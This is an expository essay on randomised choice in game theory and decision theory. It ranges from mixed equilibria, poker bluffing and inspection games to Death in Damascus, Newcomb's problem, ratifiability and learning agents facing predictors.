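In a published comment on the paper, John Harsanyi objected that this approach throws away information. If the players are rational and expect each other to be, those facts limit what each can reasonably believe. He thought the theory helps players form sensible expectations even when they are not fully rational.

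Whatever probabilities Ann assigns to Bob's moves, a coin toss cannot give her a higher expected payoff than her best action. Harsanyi has a point about where those probabilities should come from, but their source does not affect this result. Ann can do strictly better by randomising only if she has no single probability distribution over Bob's moves, or if his move depends on how she chooses hers.

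### Mixtures as beliefs

*Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) describes a view on which each player takes a definite action rather than randomising, and the mixture represents the other player's uncertainty about that action. Saying that Row plays Top with probability 1/2 means that Column thinks Top and Bottom are equally likely. So it makes sense that Column's payoffs determine the probability, since it describes Column's belief.

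Aumann and Brandenburger prove that two players' beliefs form a Nash equilibrium if both players know the payoffs, know that the other is rational and know what the other believes. The lopsided game shows why. Suppose that Column thinks Top has a probability of 0.6, and that Row knows this. Column expects 1.4 from Left and 1.6 from Right, so Column will play Right. Row can work this out and will play Bottom. But Column knows what Row believes and that Row is rational, so Column cannot go on thinking that Top is likely. The only probability of Top that Column can consistently believe is 1/2. In general, any action that one player thinks the other might take must be a best reply to the other's beliefs, which is what equilibrium requires.

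With three or more players, two of them may hold different beliefs about a third, so Aumann and Brandenburger require stronger conditions. Any differences in the players' beliefs must come only from differences in their information, and those beliefs must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

The theorem explains mixed equilibria without requiring players to randomise, but it doesn't help an engineer write Row's program. Row is indifferent between Top and Bottom, and the theorem assumes that Column is unsure which one Row will play, but in practice something has to keep Column unsure.

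### Moods and cards

In 1973 Harsanyi showed that small private differences in taste are enough to make a player's choice unpredictable to an opponent. In an example of Zollman's, Ann gets a bonus of εδ whenever she plays heads. ε is public, but δ is drawn uniformly at random between −1 and 2, and only Ann sees it. Bob has a similar bonus with his own δ.

Suppose that Ann plays heads with probability q and Bob with probability p. Ann does best to play heads if 2p − 1 + εδ is at least 1 − 2p, which means that her δ is at least (2 − 4p)/ε. Bob does best to play heads if his δ is at least (4q − 2)/ε. Since the range of δ has length 3,

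q = [2 − (2 − 4p)/ε] / 3 and p = [2 − (4q − 2)/ε] / 3.

Solving the two equations together gives:

| ε | Ann plays heads if her δ is at least | Probability | Bob plays heads if his δ is at least | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.640 | 0.56 | 0.480 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.513 | 0.53 | 0.489 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.501 | 0.50 | 0.499 |

Ann never tosses a coin, and she almost always strictly prefers the side she plays. Bob cannot see her δ, so her choices look to him like tosses of a coin that becomes fairer as the bonuses shrink. By Harsanyi's purification theorem, every mixed equilibrium in almost all finite games is the limit of deterministic equilibria of this kind. The players' moods must be independent, because otherwise Bob could use his own mood to help predict Ann's choice.

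Mixed equilibria are harder to purify in games that unfold in stages, and some have no deterministic counterpart. In *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*, Bhaskar and Stinchcombe (2024) add an independent private bonus to every possible ending of such a game and use the result to judge which equilibria are credible.

Purification applies better to people than to machines, because a person's moods vary from day to day, but a program with fixed payoffs may have nothing private that varies.

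In poker, the cards themselves are private. Zollman simplifies a game that the mathematicians Richard Bellman and David Blackwell analysed in 1949. Each player puts in 1 unit. The responder's card is face up and shows, say, 0.6. The bettor's card is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only the bettor sees it. The bettor may bet 2 units or check. After a check, the higher card wins the pot. After a bet, the responder either folds and loses 1 unit, or calls and wins or loses 3 units.

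The bettor should always bet with a card above 0.6. With a lower card, the bettor will lose unless the responder folds, so betting is a bluff. If a bettor never bluffs, the responder can safely fold to every bet. If the bettor always bluffs, the responder can call every time. The ideal is to bluff with one losing card in three:

| The bettor bets with | If the responder always folds | If the responder always calls |
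|---|---|---|
| Winning cards only | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Every card | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Winning cards, and one losing card in three at random | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Winning cards, and every card below 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The last policy is deterministic but does exactly as well as the one above it, because the random deal already provides all the randomness the bettor needs. The policy bluffs with cards below 0.2, which make up a third of the losing cards, and the responder cannot tell a bluff from a bet on a winning card.

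Players may not need to randomise when both cards are hidden. Bellman and Blackwell (1950), in *On Games Involving Bluffing*, solve a game in which the first player bets or folds, and the second player then calls or folds. If the bet is twice the ante, the first player bets with any card above 1/4, and the second calls with any card above 1/2. Bellman and Blackwell had expected the players to need mixed strategies, and report "considerable surprise" that they did not. They add that, under mild assumptions, deterministic strategies in games of this type can come as close as one likes to the results of any mixed strategy.

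The responder with the face-up card should call half of the bets, but has no hidden card to use in choosing which half. Zollman mentions other facts that poker players use in place of a coin, such as how long they have been at the table or how much money an opponent has. These work only as long as nobody guesses what the player is using. The opponent's uncertainty is what matters for Ann, the bettor and the responder, and randomising is just one way to create it.

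### When only chance will do

Suppose the opponent knows the agent's program and all its inputs, so the agent has no private information, such as a mood or a hidden card. Each day for T days, the program must forecast whether a price will rise or fall. It has two advisers, one who always says "rise" and one who always says "fall". Its regret is the number of mistakes it makes minus the number the better adviser makes.

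An adversary who controls the price can run a copy of any deterministic program, however sophisticated, see its forecast and move the price the other way. The program is then wrong on all T days. Exactly one of the two advisers is wrong each day, so the better one makes at most T/2 mistakes, and the program's regret is at least T/2.

A program that randomises can do far better. It gives each adviser a weight of exp(−η × mistakes so far), where η is a small positive number, and each day it follows an adviser picked at random with probability proportional to weight. The adversary may know this rule and all the past draws, but has to fix the day's price before the day's draw. The proof that this works tracks the total weight W, for N advisers:

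1. W starts at N. If the program has a probability m of being wrong on some day, advisers with a share m of the weight are wrong, and W shrinks by a factor of 1 − m(1 − e^(−η)).
2. The logarithm of that factor is at most −ηm + η²/8, a standard inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding. If M is the program's expected number of mistakes over T days, ln W therefore ends at no more than ln N − ηM + η²T/8.
3. W is never less than the best adviser's own weight. If that adviser makes L mistakes, ln W is at least −ηL.

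Putting the last two steps together gives

M − L ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8,

and choosing η = √(8 ln N / T) makes the right-hand side √(T ln N / 2).

| Over 10,000 days | Regret |
|---|---|
| Any deterministic program, two advisers | at least 5,000 |
| Randomised weighting, two advisers | at most 59 on average |
| Randomised weighting, 1,000 advisers | at most 186 on average |

No method could do much better with two advisers. If a fair coin decides whether the price rises or falls each day, every program is wrong on 5,000 days on average, while the better adviser, by luck, is wrong on only about 4,960. Randomising alone is not enough. A program that tossed a fair coin every day would be wrong on 5,000 days on average, and if the price rose every day its average regret would be 5,000.

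Yudkowsky advised looking for the place where the non-random version does something stupid. There is no such place here, because the adversary can copy any better forecasting rule. However, the example requires a very strong adversary, who can run the program ahead of time and act on the result. An agent that was sure of facing one would strictly prefer to randomise, even if it cared only about its average result, because the state of the world would depend on how it chose. A pseudorandom draw would work just as well, as long as the adversary does not have the seed and cannot work it out.

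### Letting the opponent see the odds

An agent can also gain by showing its probabilities to others. Suppose that a firm can comply with a pollution rule or cheat, and that an inspector can visit or stay away. Each cell gives the inspector's payoff and then the firm's:

| | Firm complies | Firm cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | −1, 0 | −3, −8 |
| Inspector stays away | 0, 0 | −10, 2 |

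If the inspector and the firm choose at the same time, the only equilibrium is mixed. The inspector visits with probability 0.2, which makes the firm indifferent between cheating and complying, since 0.8 × 2 = 0.2 × 8. The firm cheats with probability 1/8, which makes the inspector indifferent between visiting and staying away. The inspector's average payoff is −1.25.

Suppose that the inspector commits to visiting with probability 0.21, and that the firm finds this out before it decides. Cheating would lower the firm's expected payoff by 0.1, so it complies, and the inspector's payoff is −0.21. Visiting one percentage point more often than in equilibrium removes five sixths of the inspector's equilibrium loss. The inspector must randomise to achieve this, because the best deterministic commitment, visiting every time, gives a payoff of −1. The inspector, an ordinary expected-utility maximiser,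 strictly prefers to randomise because the firm responds to the policy and not just to the visit.

The firm must know the probability of an inspection but not whether the inspector will come on a given day. If it knew each morning, it would cheat on the 79 per cent of days without an inspection, and the inspector's payoff would drop to −8.11. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Information-Flow Control via Protocol Composition* proves a general result of this kind for attacks on secret data: an attacker who sees the outcome of the defender's random choice does at least as well as one who does not.

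The inspector must also keep to the commitment. Once the firm complies, every visit wastes 1 unit, so the inspector is tempted to skip visits that the draw calls for. If the firm suspects this, it will start to cheat again. One solution is to let a program draw the schedule and have someone else check that the inspector follows it.

In 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began to schedule vehicle checkpoints and dog patrols with ARMOR, a program developed by Milind Tambe's group at the University of Southern California. ARMOR models a game in which the police commit to patrol probabilities and attackers watch for long enough to learn how often each place is visited. It calculates the best probabilities for the police, given the damage an attack on each target would do, and draws a schedule at random from them. Busy terminals therefore get more patrols, but no terminal is reliably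 unguarded at a given hour. Attacks on airports are too rare to show how many the schedule prevented.

### Programs that learn to bluff

Randomised weighting can also find minimax strategies. If Ann and Bob both use it in a long series of matching pennies, neither can have much regret by the end, so their average frequencies come close to a pair of minimax strategies. But their probabilities at any moment may keep circling the equilibrium.

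Many poker programs learn in a related way, by playing against themselves and keeping track of regret at every decision. In 2015, researchers at the University of Alberta used this method on two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. They found a strategy against which even a perfect opponent would win, on average, less than a thousandth of the big blind (a compulsory opening bet) per hand. Two years later, the program Libratus beat champion players at the version without fixed bet sizes. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that Libratus made aggressive "overbets" that were not part of top-level play at the time.

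Hidden information makes it hard to value a single move. A chess program can look for the move that leads to the best position, but the value of a bluff in poker depends on how often the player would have made the same bet with a good hand, because the opponent has to judge which is more likely. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, explain that the most successful earlier methods need more computation as the amount of hidden information grows. A Texas hold'em player can have any of 1,326 hands, while in Stratego, a board game in which players arrange 40 pieces in secret, there are more than 10³³ possible arrangements.

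Their program, Ataraxos, learned Stratego by playing against itself, shifting probability towards decisions that led to wins. Without constraints, this kind of learning tends to cycle, much as the goalkeeper's reasoning did. The researchers therefore used regularisation, which stops a policy from changing too freely, and matching limits on the size of each change. As training went on, they weakened the regularisation and made the changes smaller. A second network learned to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. During a game, Ataraxos draws its opening arrangement at random from the distribution it has learned. For each later move, it generates several possible arrangements of the opponent's pieces, plays out its options against each, and adjusts its probabilities before choosing.

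Ataraxos, which cost a few thousand dollars to train, played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer knew that its strategy would not change and had time between games to look for weaknesses, which the former world champion Vincent de Boer considered a large handicap for the program. The series in effect tested the minimax idea, since an opponent who studies a true minimax strategy still cannot exploit it. However, twenty games cannot show that Ataraxos has such a strategy, and unlike the Alberta strategy, it comes with no calculation of how much a perfect opponent could win against it.

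The method also works in other games. Ataraxos won all four of its 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players of Barrage Stratego, a shorter variant that calls for more bluffing. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) used four graphics processors for seven days to train a program for an online war game with hidden information. They found that a running average of the network's parameters during training played better than the latest version. The program finished first in all ten weekly rankings over two months and beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

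Those players still won 26 and 36 per cent of their games. Strong Stratego play requires a lot of randomising, so a competent player beats a top player more often than in chess. This is partly why Sokota and colleagues scheduled a long series against Niemeijer.

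## Choosing when someone has predicted the choice

Pim Niemeijer looked for weaknesses in Ataraxos between games, whereas a predictor finishes this work before the game begins. It forecasts the agent's choice and acts on the forecast before the agent chooses, so the agent cannot change what the predictor has done. Philosophers disagree about whether the state of the world then depends on how the agent chooses, and therefore about whether the agent has a reason to toss a coin.

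### Death in Damascus

Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced the standard example in the 1970s. A man in Damascus learns that Death will come for him tomorrow, in either Damascus or Aleppo. Death has already picked the city by predicting where the man will be, and is almost never wrong. The man can stay or ride to Aleppo. Survival is worth 10 to him, and death is worth 0.

Tossing a coin can save the man only if Death can't foresee which city he will go to, since a Death who foresees the act always finds him. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, distinguishes predictors who foresee only the probabilities that an agent gives to its acts from predictors who also foresee the resulting act. If Death foresees only the probabilities, he goes to the likelier city, so the man's chance of survival is the probability that he goes to the other one.

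| How the man chooses | Death foresees only the odds | Death foresees the act |
|---|---|---|
| Either city outright | 0 | 0 |
| Coin that picks Aleppo 70 per cent of the time | 3 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 5 | 0 |

Plommer thinks the story needs a Death who foresees the act, because its point is that nobody can cheat death. A machine could face a predictor like that, or one who knows only the odds of each action. Someone who has a robot's program can work out the odds, and someone who also has the seed of its pseudorandom generator can foresee the action itself.

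### Two ways to value a coin toss

Evidential decision theory treats an act as evidence about the state. Causal decision theory counts only what the act can bring about. In symbols,

evidential value of a = Σ p(s | a) · U(a, s),

causal value of a = Σ p(s) · U(a, s),

where p(s | a) is the probability of state s given that the agent does a, and the states are facts that the act cannot affect, such as where Death is waiting.

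Suppose Death foresees only the odds, and the man thinks Death is in Aleppo with probability x. On the causal theory, riding to Aleppo is worth 10(1 − x), staying is worth 10x, and tossing a fair coin is worth their average, 5. The theorem about mixtures applies, so the coin is never strictly better than both cities. On the evidential theory, each city is worth 0, because choosing it is evidence that Death is there. Tossing the coin is worth 5, because it is no evidence of which city Death has picked. The evidential theorist therefore rejects the theorem's premise that the state does not depend on how the agent chooses, while the causal theorist keeps it.

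### Newcomb's problem with a coin

The physicist William Newcomb devised a problem that Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A very reliable predictor has put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone.

Evidential theorists take one box, because doing so is strong evidence that it contains the million. Causal theorists take both, because the contents are already settled and the two boxes together always hold $1,000 more than that one alone.

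An agent facing Newcomb's problem might be able to win both prizes by randomising. Suppose the predictor foresees only the probability of each choice, and fills the opaque box whenever one-boxing is more likely. An agent who takes one box with probability 0.51 then always gets the million, and also gets the $1,000 almost half the time. Nozick ruled this out by stipulating that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if the agent randomises.

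| Predictor | One box | Both boxes | Coin that picks one box 51 per cent of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foresees only the odds, and fills the box if one-boxing is likelier | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000,490 |
| Foresees the act | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $510,490 |
| Follows Nozick's rule | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $490 |

An evidential theorist uses these figures and so would toss the coin against a predictor who foresees only the odds. Under Nozick's rule, every coin is worth less than taking both boxes. A causal theorist doesn't use these figures. If m is the probability that the box is full, and the draw is independent of the contents, a coin that picks one box with probability p has a causal value of 1,000,000m + 1,000(1 − p). This is highest when p is 0, whatever m is.

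### Ratifiable choices

In Damascus, the causal theory's advice depends on where the man thinks Death is, and this belief changes as he makes up his mind. If he decides to stay, he becomes confident that Death is in Damascus and wants to leave, but if he decides to leave, he becomes confident that Death is where he is going and wants to stay.

In 1983 Richard Jeffrey proposed that a rational choice should be ratifiable, meaning that it still looks best once the agent takes into account having made it. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is ratifiable but taking only one is not, because someone sure of taking one box expects it to be full and would gain $1,000 by taking the other as well. Jeffrey hoped that this requirement would reconcile the evidential and causal theories, but according to *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023), David Lewis and Brian Skyrms argued that such attempts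 fail.

Neither city is ratifiable for the man in Damascus. Harper argued in 1986 that the man should choose a mixture, assuming Death can foresee the odds but not the draw. If the man settles on even odds, he thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, so he has no reason to change his mind.

Skyrms, and later Frank Arntzenius, described how an agent could reach such a mixture by deliberating. Plommer illustrates this with a game show. The host has predicted which of two boxes, A and B, the contestant will open, and has put $100 in the other. The contestant also gets a $10 bonus for opening A.

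1. The contestant starts out undecided, with a probability of 1/2 for each of their own acts. They therefore think that the money is equally likely to be in either box. Opening A is worth 60, opening B is worth 50, and their present state of indecision is worth the average, 55.
2. A is worth more than 55, so they lean towards it. Suppose that the probability of opening A rises to 0.6. The host has probably foreseen this, so the chance that the money is in A falls to 0.4. Now A is worth 50 and B is worth 60, and they lean back.
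3. By making smaller and smaller adjustments, they settle on opening A with probability 0.55. Both boxes are then worth 55, and deliberation stops.

This resting point is a deliberational equilibrium. Arntzenius's motive was a principle he named after Edith Piaf, that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting a decision. Harper thinks an agent at the equilibrium has become a chance device and must follow the mixture, while James Joyce thinks the agent may pick either option.

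The ratifiable mixture need not be the most profitable policy. Suppose the host can foresee only the probability that the contestant will open A, and puts the money there whenever that probability is below 0.55. A contestant who opens A with probability 0.54 is sure the money is there and wins $59.40 on average, compared with $55 at the equilibrium. But they would then want to open A for certain, just as the inspector in the last section wanted to skip visits once the firm complied.

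If the host foresees the act, no mixture is ratifiable. A contestant who opens A with probability p never finds the $100, so the mixture is worth only 10p. Given the same beliefs about where the money is, opening A outright has a causal value of 110 − 100p, which is always more. Plommer argues that Skyrms and Arntzenius go wrong by valuing a mixture at the average of its parts even when the draw is linked to the state. Suppose two pets, Tom and Tim, are brothers, equally likely to be cats or dogs. An even-money bet on Tim being either animal is fair, but anyone who agrees to bet on "dog" if Tom is a cat, and on "cat" if Tom is a dog, is certain to lose.

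### Probabilities for one's own acts

The contestant starts deliberating with probabilities for their own acts. The man in Damascus needs them too, because the probability that Death is in a city depends on how likely the man is to go there. A causal theorist does not need them in Newcomb's problem, since taking both boxes is better whatever the probability that the opaque box is full.

Isaac Levi denied that agents can coherently assign probabilities to their own acts while they are still deciding. In Levi's phrase, deliberation crowds out prediction. One argument for this view assumes that a person's probabilities show in the odds at which they would bet. Someone free to choose an act could accept a bet on it at almost any odds and then win by doing it, so their betting would reveal nothing about how likely they thought the act was.

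Joyce and Alan Hájek both defend assigning probabilities to one's own choices while deliberating. One reply to the betting argument against such probabilities is that offering the bet gives the person a new reason to act, so it interferes with the belief it was meant to measure. Hájek argues that deliberation requires these probabilities, and Lu sides with him in *On Dicing with Death*.

Much of the reasoning about ratifiability still holds even if Levi is right. Lu points out that the man can ask himself where Death would be if he had decided to stay, and this is enough to show that the causal theory does not recommend either city outright. Someone who has committed to following a coin toss can also give each act a probability of 1/2, because they have finished deciding and the coin will determine what they do. Levi's objection is a more serious problem for Skyrms's model, which needs probabilities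 for acts before the agent has decided anything.

### Dicing with Death

In 2014, Arif Ahmed used the coin to argue against causal decision theory. In his example, a merchant in Damascus offers to toss a fair coin for the man, charging a small fee d. Death can foresee whether the man accepts, but not how the coin will land. Lu divides Ahmed's argument into three premises: causal decision theory does not recommend the toss, the toss is the only rational choice, and a theory that fails to recommend the only rational choice is wrong.

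Lu accepts that the causal theory does not recommend the toss. Whatever probability the man gives to Death being in each city, at least one city has a causal value of 5 or more, while the toss is worth only 5 − d after the fee d. On the evidential theory, each city is worth about 0, so the man should pay any fee below about 5 for the toss.

The claim that tossing is the only rational choice is less secure. If deliberation turns the man into a chance device, as Harper suggests, he can randomise for free. Wolfgang Schwarz's blog post *Dicing with death* replies to Ahmed by distinguishing four cases, according to whether Death can foresee the coin and whatever breaks the tie when the man is undecided. The average results appear to be:

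| Death can foresee | Causal theorist | Evidential theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 − d |
| The coin only | 5 | 0 |
| The tie-break only | 0 | 5 − d |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Evidential theorists do better only if Death can foresee the tie-break but not the coin. Lu doubts that this is possible, because past behaviour is a poor guide to a unique event and a simulation of the man's reasoning would end in the same indecision as the man. That may be true of people, but a program may break ties by taking the first option on a list, and anyone who runs a copy will see which option that is. If the program can also pay for a random number from a physical device, its situation is the one that favours Ahmed's view.

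Schwarz argues that the causal theory recommends nothing in this case. An undecided man is sure to die, so going straight to either city looks better to him than staying undecided. If he is sure that he will toss the coin, going straight to Aleppo looks better, because it seems to give the same chance of survival without the fee. Schwarz doesn't think this proves that tossing is rational. If the fee were the loss of both arms, a man about to toss might well wonder why he shouldn't just ride to Aleppo. Perhaps no choice is rational, or perhaps the theory needs an extra rule to rank unstable choices, which would rank tossing first.

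Lu also denies that a good theory must recommend the toss, and compares two penalty kicks. In both, the goalkeeper saves 99 per cent of shots, and the kicker has a gadget that randomises the direction of the kick but leaves a small scar. If the goalkeeper reads the kicker's movements at the last moment, the kicker should use the gadget. If the goalkeeper chose a side when the kicker walked onto the pitch, and has kept both eyes shut since, Lu thinks the gadget is useless. Causal theorists will agree, but evidential theorists will point out that the goalkeeper with closed eyes still stops nearly every ordinary kick and would stop only half of the randomised ones. The example therefore does not settle the disagreement. Lu concedes that causal theorists would do badly against Death if they could not randomise by themselves, but blames the situation rather than the theory.

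Solomon argues in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated* that risk aversion deals with a similar problem, The Frustrater, but admits that it cannot fully explain Ahmed's case. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) proposes functional decision theory, under which agents choose the output of their decision procedure that would have the best results. If Death predicts by running that procedure, the output "toss" gives the man an even chance of survival and "Aleppo" gives him none, so he should pay for the coin.

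### A bet that causal theorists lose

A seller who is only modestly good at prediction could make money from causal decision theorists. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a seller who offers two boxes for $1 each. The buyer may buy one box or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy, and her predictions are right 75 per cent of the time.

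At most one box is empty, so a causal theorist must think that at least one box has at least a 50% chance of holding $3. Buying that box therefore seems to gain at least 0.5 × 3 − 1 = $0.50 on average. But the seller predicts the buyer's choice correctly three times in four, so the chosen box holds $3 only one time in four and the buyer loses $0.25 on average. An evidential theorist expects this loss and buys nothing.

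The loss becomes certain if the seller offers the day before to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer, a causal theorist, expects to buy a box the next day and lose $0.25, so they pay. They could have kept their money by refusing both offers.

The seller can still profit if she correctly guesses which of the two boxes a buyer will take 55 per cent of the time instead of 75, by putting $2.10 in the other box. The purchase then seems to be worth at least 5 cents, but the buyer loses 5.5 cents on average. Most people are probably predictable enough for this. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds and won 61 per cent more often than it lost.

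A buyer who chooses a box by tossing a coin that the seller cannot predict has at least an even chance of getting $3, and so gains at least $0.50 on average. However, the causal theory permits the toss only when the boxes seem equally good, and even then it also permits breaking the tie alphabetically, which still loses money. A buyer who insists on ratifiable choices has to toss the coin, since no other choice is ratifiable.

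The seller can respond with a version of Nozick's rule and leave both boxes empty if she predicts a toss. Then no choice is ratifiable. A buyer who is sure he will toss expects empty boxes and would rather buy nothing, while a buyer who is sure he will buy nothing expects both boxes to be full and would rather buy one. But the seller may not make a profit, because a buyer who suspects that she predicted a toss will buy nothing.

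She can close this gap by predicting the box as before but removing the money if she sees a coin toss. Tossing a coin then causes a loss, so even a causal theorist chooses a box outright and loses $0.25 on average, as they did without a coin.

### What learning programs do

A program that learns from rewards may never consider what its choices are evidence of, but its training can still favour one choice over another. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study programs whose rewards depend on their policy as well as on the action they take. In one of their examples, if a self-driving car drives carefully on random days, other drivers cannot tell which days those are, so careful driving may look best. Once everyone knows that such cars always drive carefully, drivers start to cut in front of them.

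The programs are value-based learners, which estimate the average reward of each action and increasingly take the one with the highest estimate. If such a learner keeps trying every action occasionally and its policy settles, its estimates will come to match the true rewards under that policy. It would then switch to any better action, so it can settle only on a ratifiable policy.

In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, a policy that takes one box with probability p earns 5 + 5p on average. At any given p, however, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, so a learner that settles on a stable policy ends up taking both. It then earns 5, when always taking one box would have earned it 10.

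In another of their examples, the best policy is random and the learner does far worse. There are two actions, and both carry a penalty of 100(p − ½)², where p is the probability of action 1. Action 1 also earns a bonus of 1. The best policy has p = 0.505 and earns about 0.50 on average. But whatever p is, action 1 earns 1 more than action 2, so the learner can only settle on always taking action 1, which earns −24.

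In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is an even mixture. A learner that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value cannot reach this mixture, so it never settles. A learner that uses the softmax rule and slowly lowers its temperature can settle on a mixture. Bell and colleagues tested one on a variant in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. If the temperature fell slowly enough, it reliably learned to go to Aleppo about two thirds of the time. This policy is both ratifiable and optimal. They also prove that in some problems even slow cooling fails, because the learner drifts away from the only ratifiable policy whenever it comes close.

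All these results assume that the environment responds to the learner's odds of choosing each act. If a predictor instead foresees each act with a fixed accuracy, and the learner cannot hide its random draws, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process. With an accurate enough predictor, the learner gets more reward in rounds when it takes one box, so it learns to do that. Similarly, *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) found that basic learners in a Newcomb-type problem came to choose the action with the highest expected utility.

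The infra-Bayesian agent that Aryal and colleagues built compares whole policies instead of single actions. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 1 and the opaque one holds 10 or nothing. If the predictor is right with probability α, the average reward is linear in the probability of taking only the opaque box, with slope 20α − 11. The agent should therefore take only the opaque box if α is above 0.55 and both boxes if it is below, and in simulations it did so. It never needs to randomise here. Aryal and colleagues say that their agent also finds the best policy in Death in Damascus, where it does have to randomise, but they give no figures for this. They told the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in Newcomb's problem, so its success there did not depend on worst-case reasoning or learning, and any program that maximised expected reward over policies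 would have done the same.

### Whose uncertainty matters

Zollman argues that the coin helps the man in Damascus because it hides his act from Death, and that the man gains nothing from being uncertain himself. Two cases in which only one of them is uncertain support this. In the first, the man follows a pseudorandom sequence and has worked out in advance that it will send him to Aleppo. If Death lacks the seed and can only guess, the man has an even chance of survival, although he is certain where he will go. In the second, the man will go to whichever city a friend has named in a sealed envelope, and Death has read the name. The man is uncertain until he opens the envelope, but he will die.

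The man may also look at the coin without wanting to toss it again, as long as Death cannot foresee anything beyond the toss. If Death can also foresee how the man will follow the coin's instructions, the man will want to toss another coin as soon as he sees the result.

A coin can also help without hiding an act. Zollman describes an acquaintance who offers a guest a large cookie and a small one, and thinks that anyone who takes the large one is greedy and anyone who takes the small one is falsely modest. Tossing a coin makes a better impression, so the guest strictly prefers to toss, and does so in full view. The acquaintance rewards randomising, whereas Nozick's predictor and the watchful seller punish it. In Bell and colleagues' example with the penalty, the reward depends on the odds themselves, and nobody needs to be ignorant of anything.

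The other half of Zollman's diagnosis holds in all these cases, because the agent never benefits from its own uncertainty. The guest would do even better by pretending to follow the coin and taking the large cookie. A machine whose program others can read may be unable to pretend, and would then have to actually randomise.

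## Whether rational agents can learn to predict one another

In Death in Damascus and Newcomb's problem, only one side makes forecasts. When two rational agents each try to predict the other, a forecast can change the behaviour it predicts. An agent predicts another well if its forecast probabilities come close to the real ones, even if it can't name the other's next action. If Ann chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin, the best possible forecast gives each action a probability of one half.

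### A box that does the opposite

In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael (2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. The box receives a forecast of which light it will flash, then flashes the other one. Such a device needs only a few lines of code and uses no randomness.

It still looks like a problem for determinism, the view that the laws of nature and the state of the world at one time fix everything that happens later. In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the position and motion of every particle and could calculate the whole future. If this intelligence has to show the box its forecast, any forecast it makes will be wrong.

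Ismael argues that there is no conflict. The forecast helps cause what the box does, so the predictor would have to predict its own forecast, revise the forecast accordingly, and so on without end. Ismael adds that nobody inside the world could have the complete knowledge Laplace imagined. Nothing travels faster than light, so at any moment some events are too far away to have affected the predictor, but near enough to affect the box before it acts.

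The only forecast of the light that cannot be correct is one that reaches the box before it acts. A predictor who puts the forecast in a sealed envelope can be right every time, and so can an onlooker who sees which forecast the box receives.

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, argued for a stronger limit. He considered a person who cares more about proving a forecast wrong than about any difference between the options, and who has all the predictor's information and time to work out what follows from it. If that information implied that the person would pick a certain option, they would see this and pick another. The information therefore cannot imply a correct forecast, even one the predictor keeps secret. Scriven applied the same argument to computers.

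David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven had assumed both the predictor and the person have enough time to compute. The predictor has to work through the person's reasoning, which includes a copy of the predictor's reasoning, and the person has to work through the predictor's. It may be impossible to give both of them enough time to finish. A person who can't finish can still choose at random, as Scriven recommends, and with four options a random choice matches the forecast one time in four.

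### Published forecasts that come true

Scriven thought people could defeat forecasts of probabilities just as easily. Someone who hears that they will turn left r per cent of the time can turn left 100 − r per cent of the time. But this fails when r is 50. A person can defeat every forecast only if their behaviour jumps at some point as the forecast changes.

In 1954 the economist Herbert Simon made the same point about elections. Suppose a candidate would get 60 per cent of the vote if the published forecast were 50 per cent, and each extra point in the forecast lowers the candidate's vote by half a point because some supporters stay at home or switch. A pollster who publishes a forecast of 56.7 per cent will be right. Simon used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem to show that if the vote responds continuously to the published forecast, there is always some forecast that will come true.

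Scriven objected that voters may not respond continuously. If a candidate gets 45 per cent whenever the forecast is above 50, and 55 per cent otherwise, every published forecast is wrong. Perfectly rational players also respond discontinuously. In matching pennies, Ann wants to match Bob, so she switches completely from tails to heads as soon as she thinks he is more likely to play heads.

### Foster and Young's theorem

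A 2001 theorem shows how much trouble this jump causes. Foster and Young's *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* replaces the money in matching pennies with small treats. If both coins show heads, Bob buys Ann an ice cream, and if both show tails, he buys her a milkshake. If Ann shows heads and Bob tails, she buys him a cola, and if Ann shows tails and Bob heads, she buys him crisps. They play once a day, and each knows only their own tastes, which never change.

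Suppose first that they care only about the present day's result.

1. For ten days Bob has alternated, starting with tails and ending with heads. Ann predicts tails for day eleven, so she will play tails for certain.
2. If Bob is a good predictor, he gives a high probability to Ann's playing tails. He wants the coins to differ, so he will play heads for certain, and Ann's forecast is wrong.
3. The same happens with any other pair of definite choices, since none of them is an equilibrium. Both can forecast well only if at least one of them is going to randomise and the other expects it.
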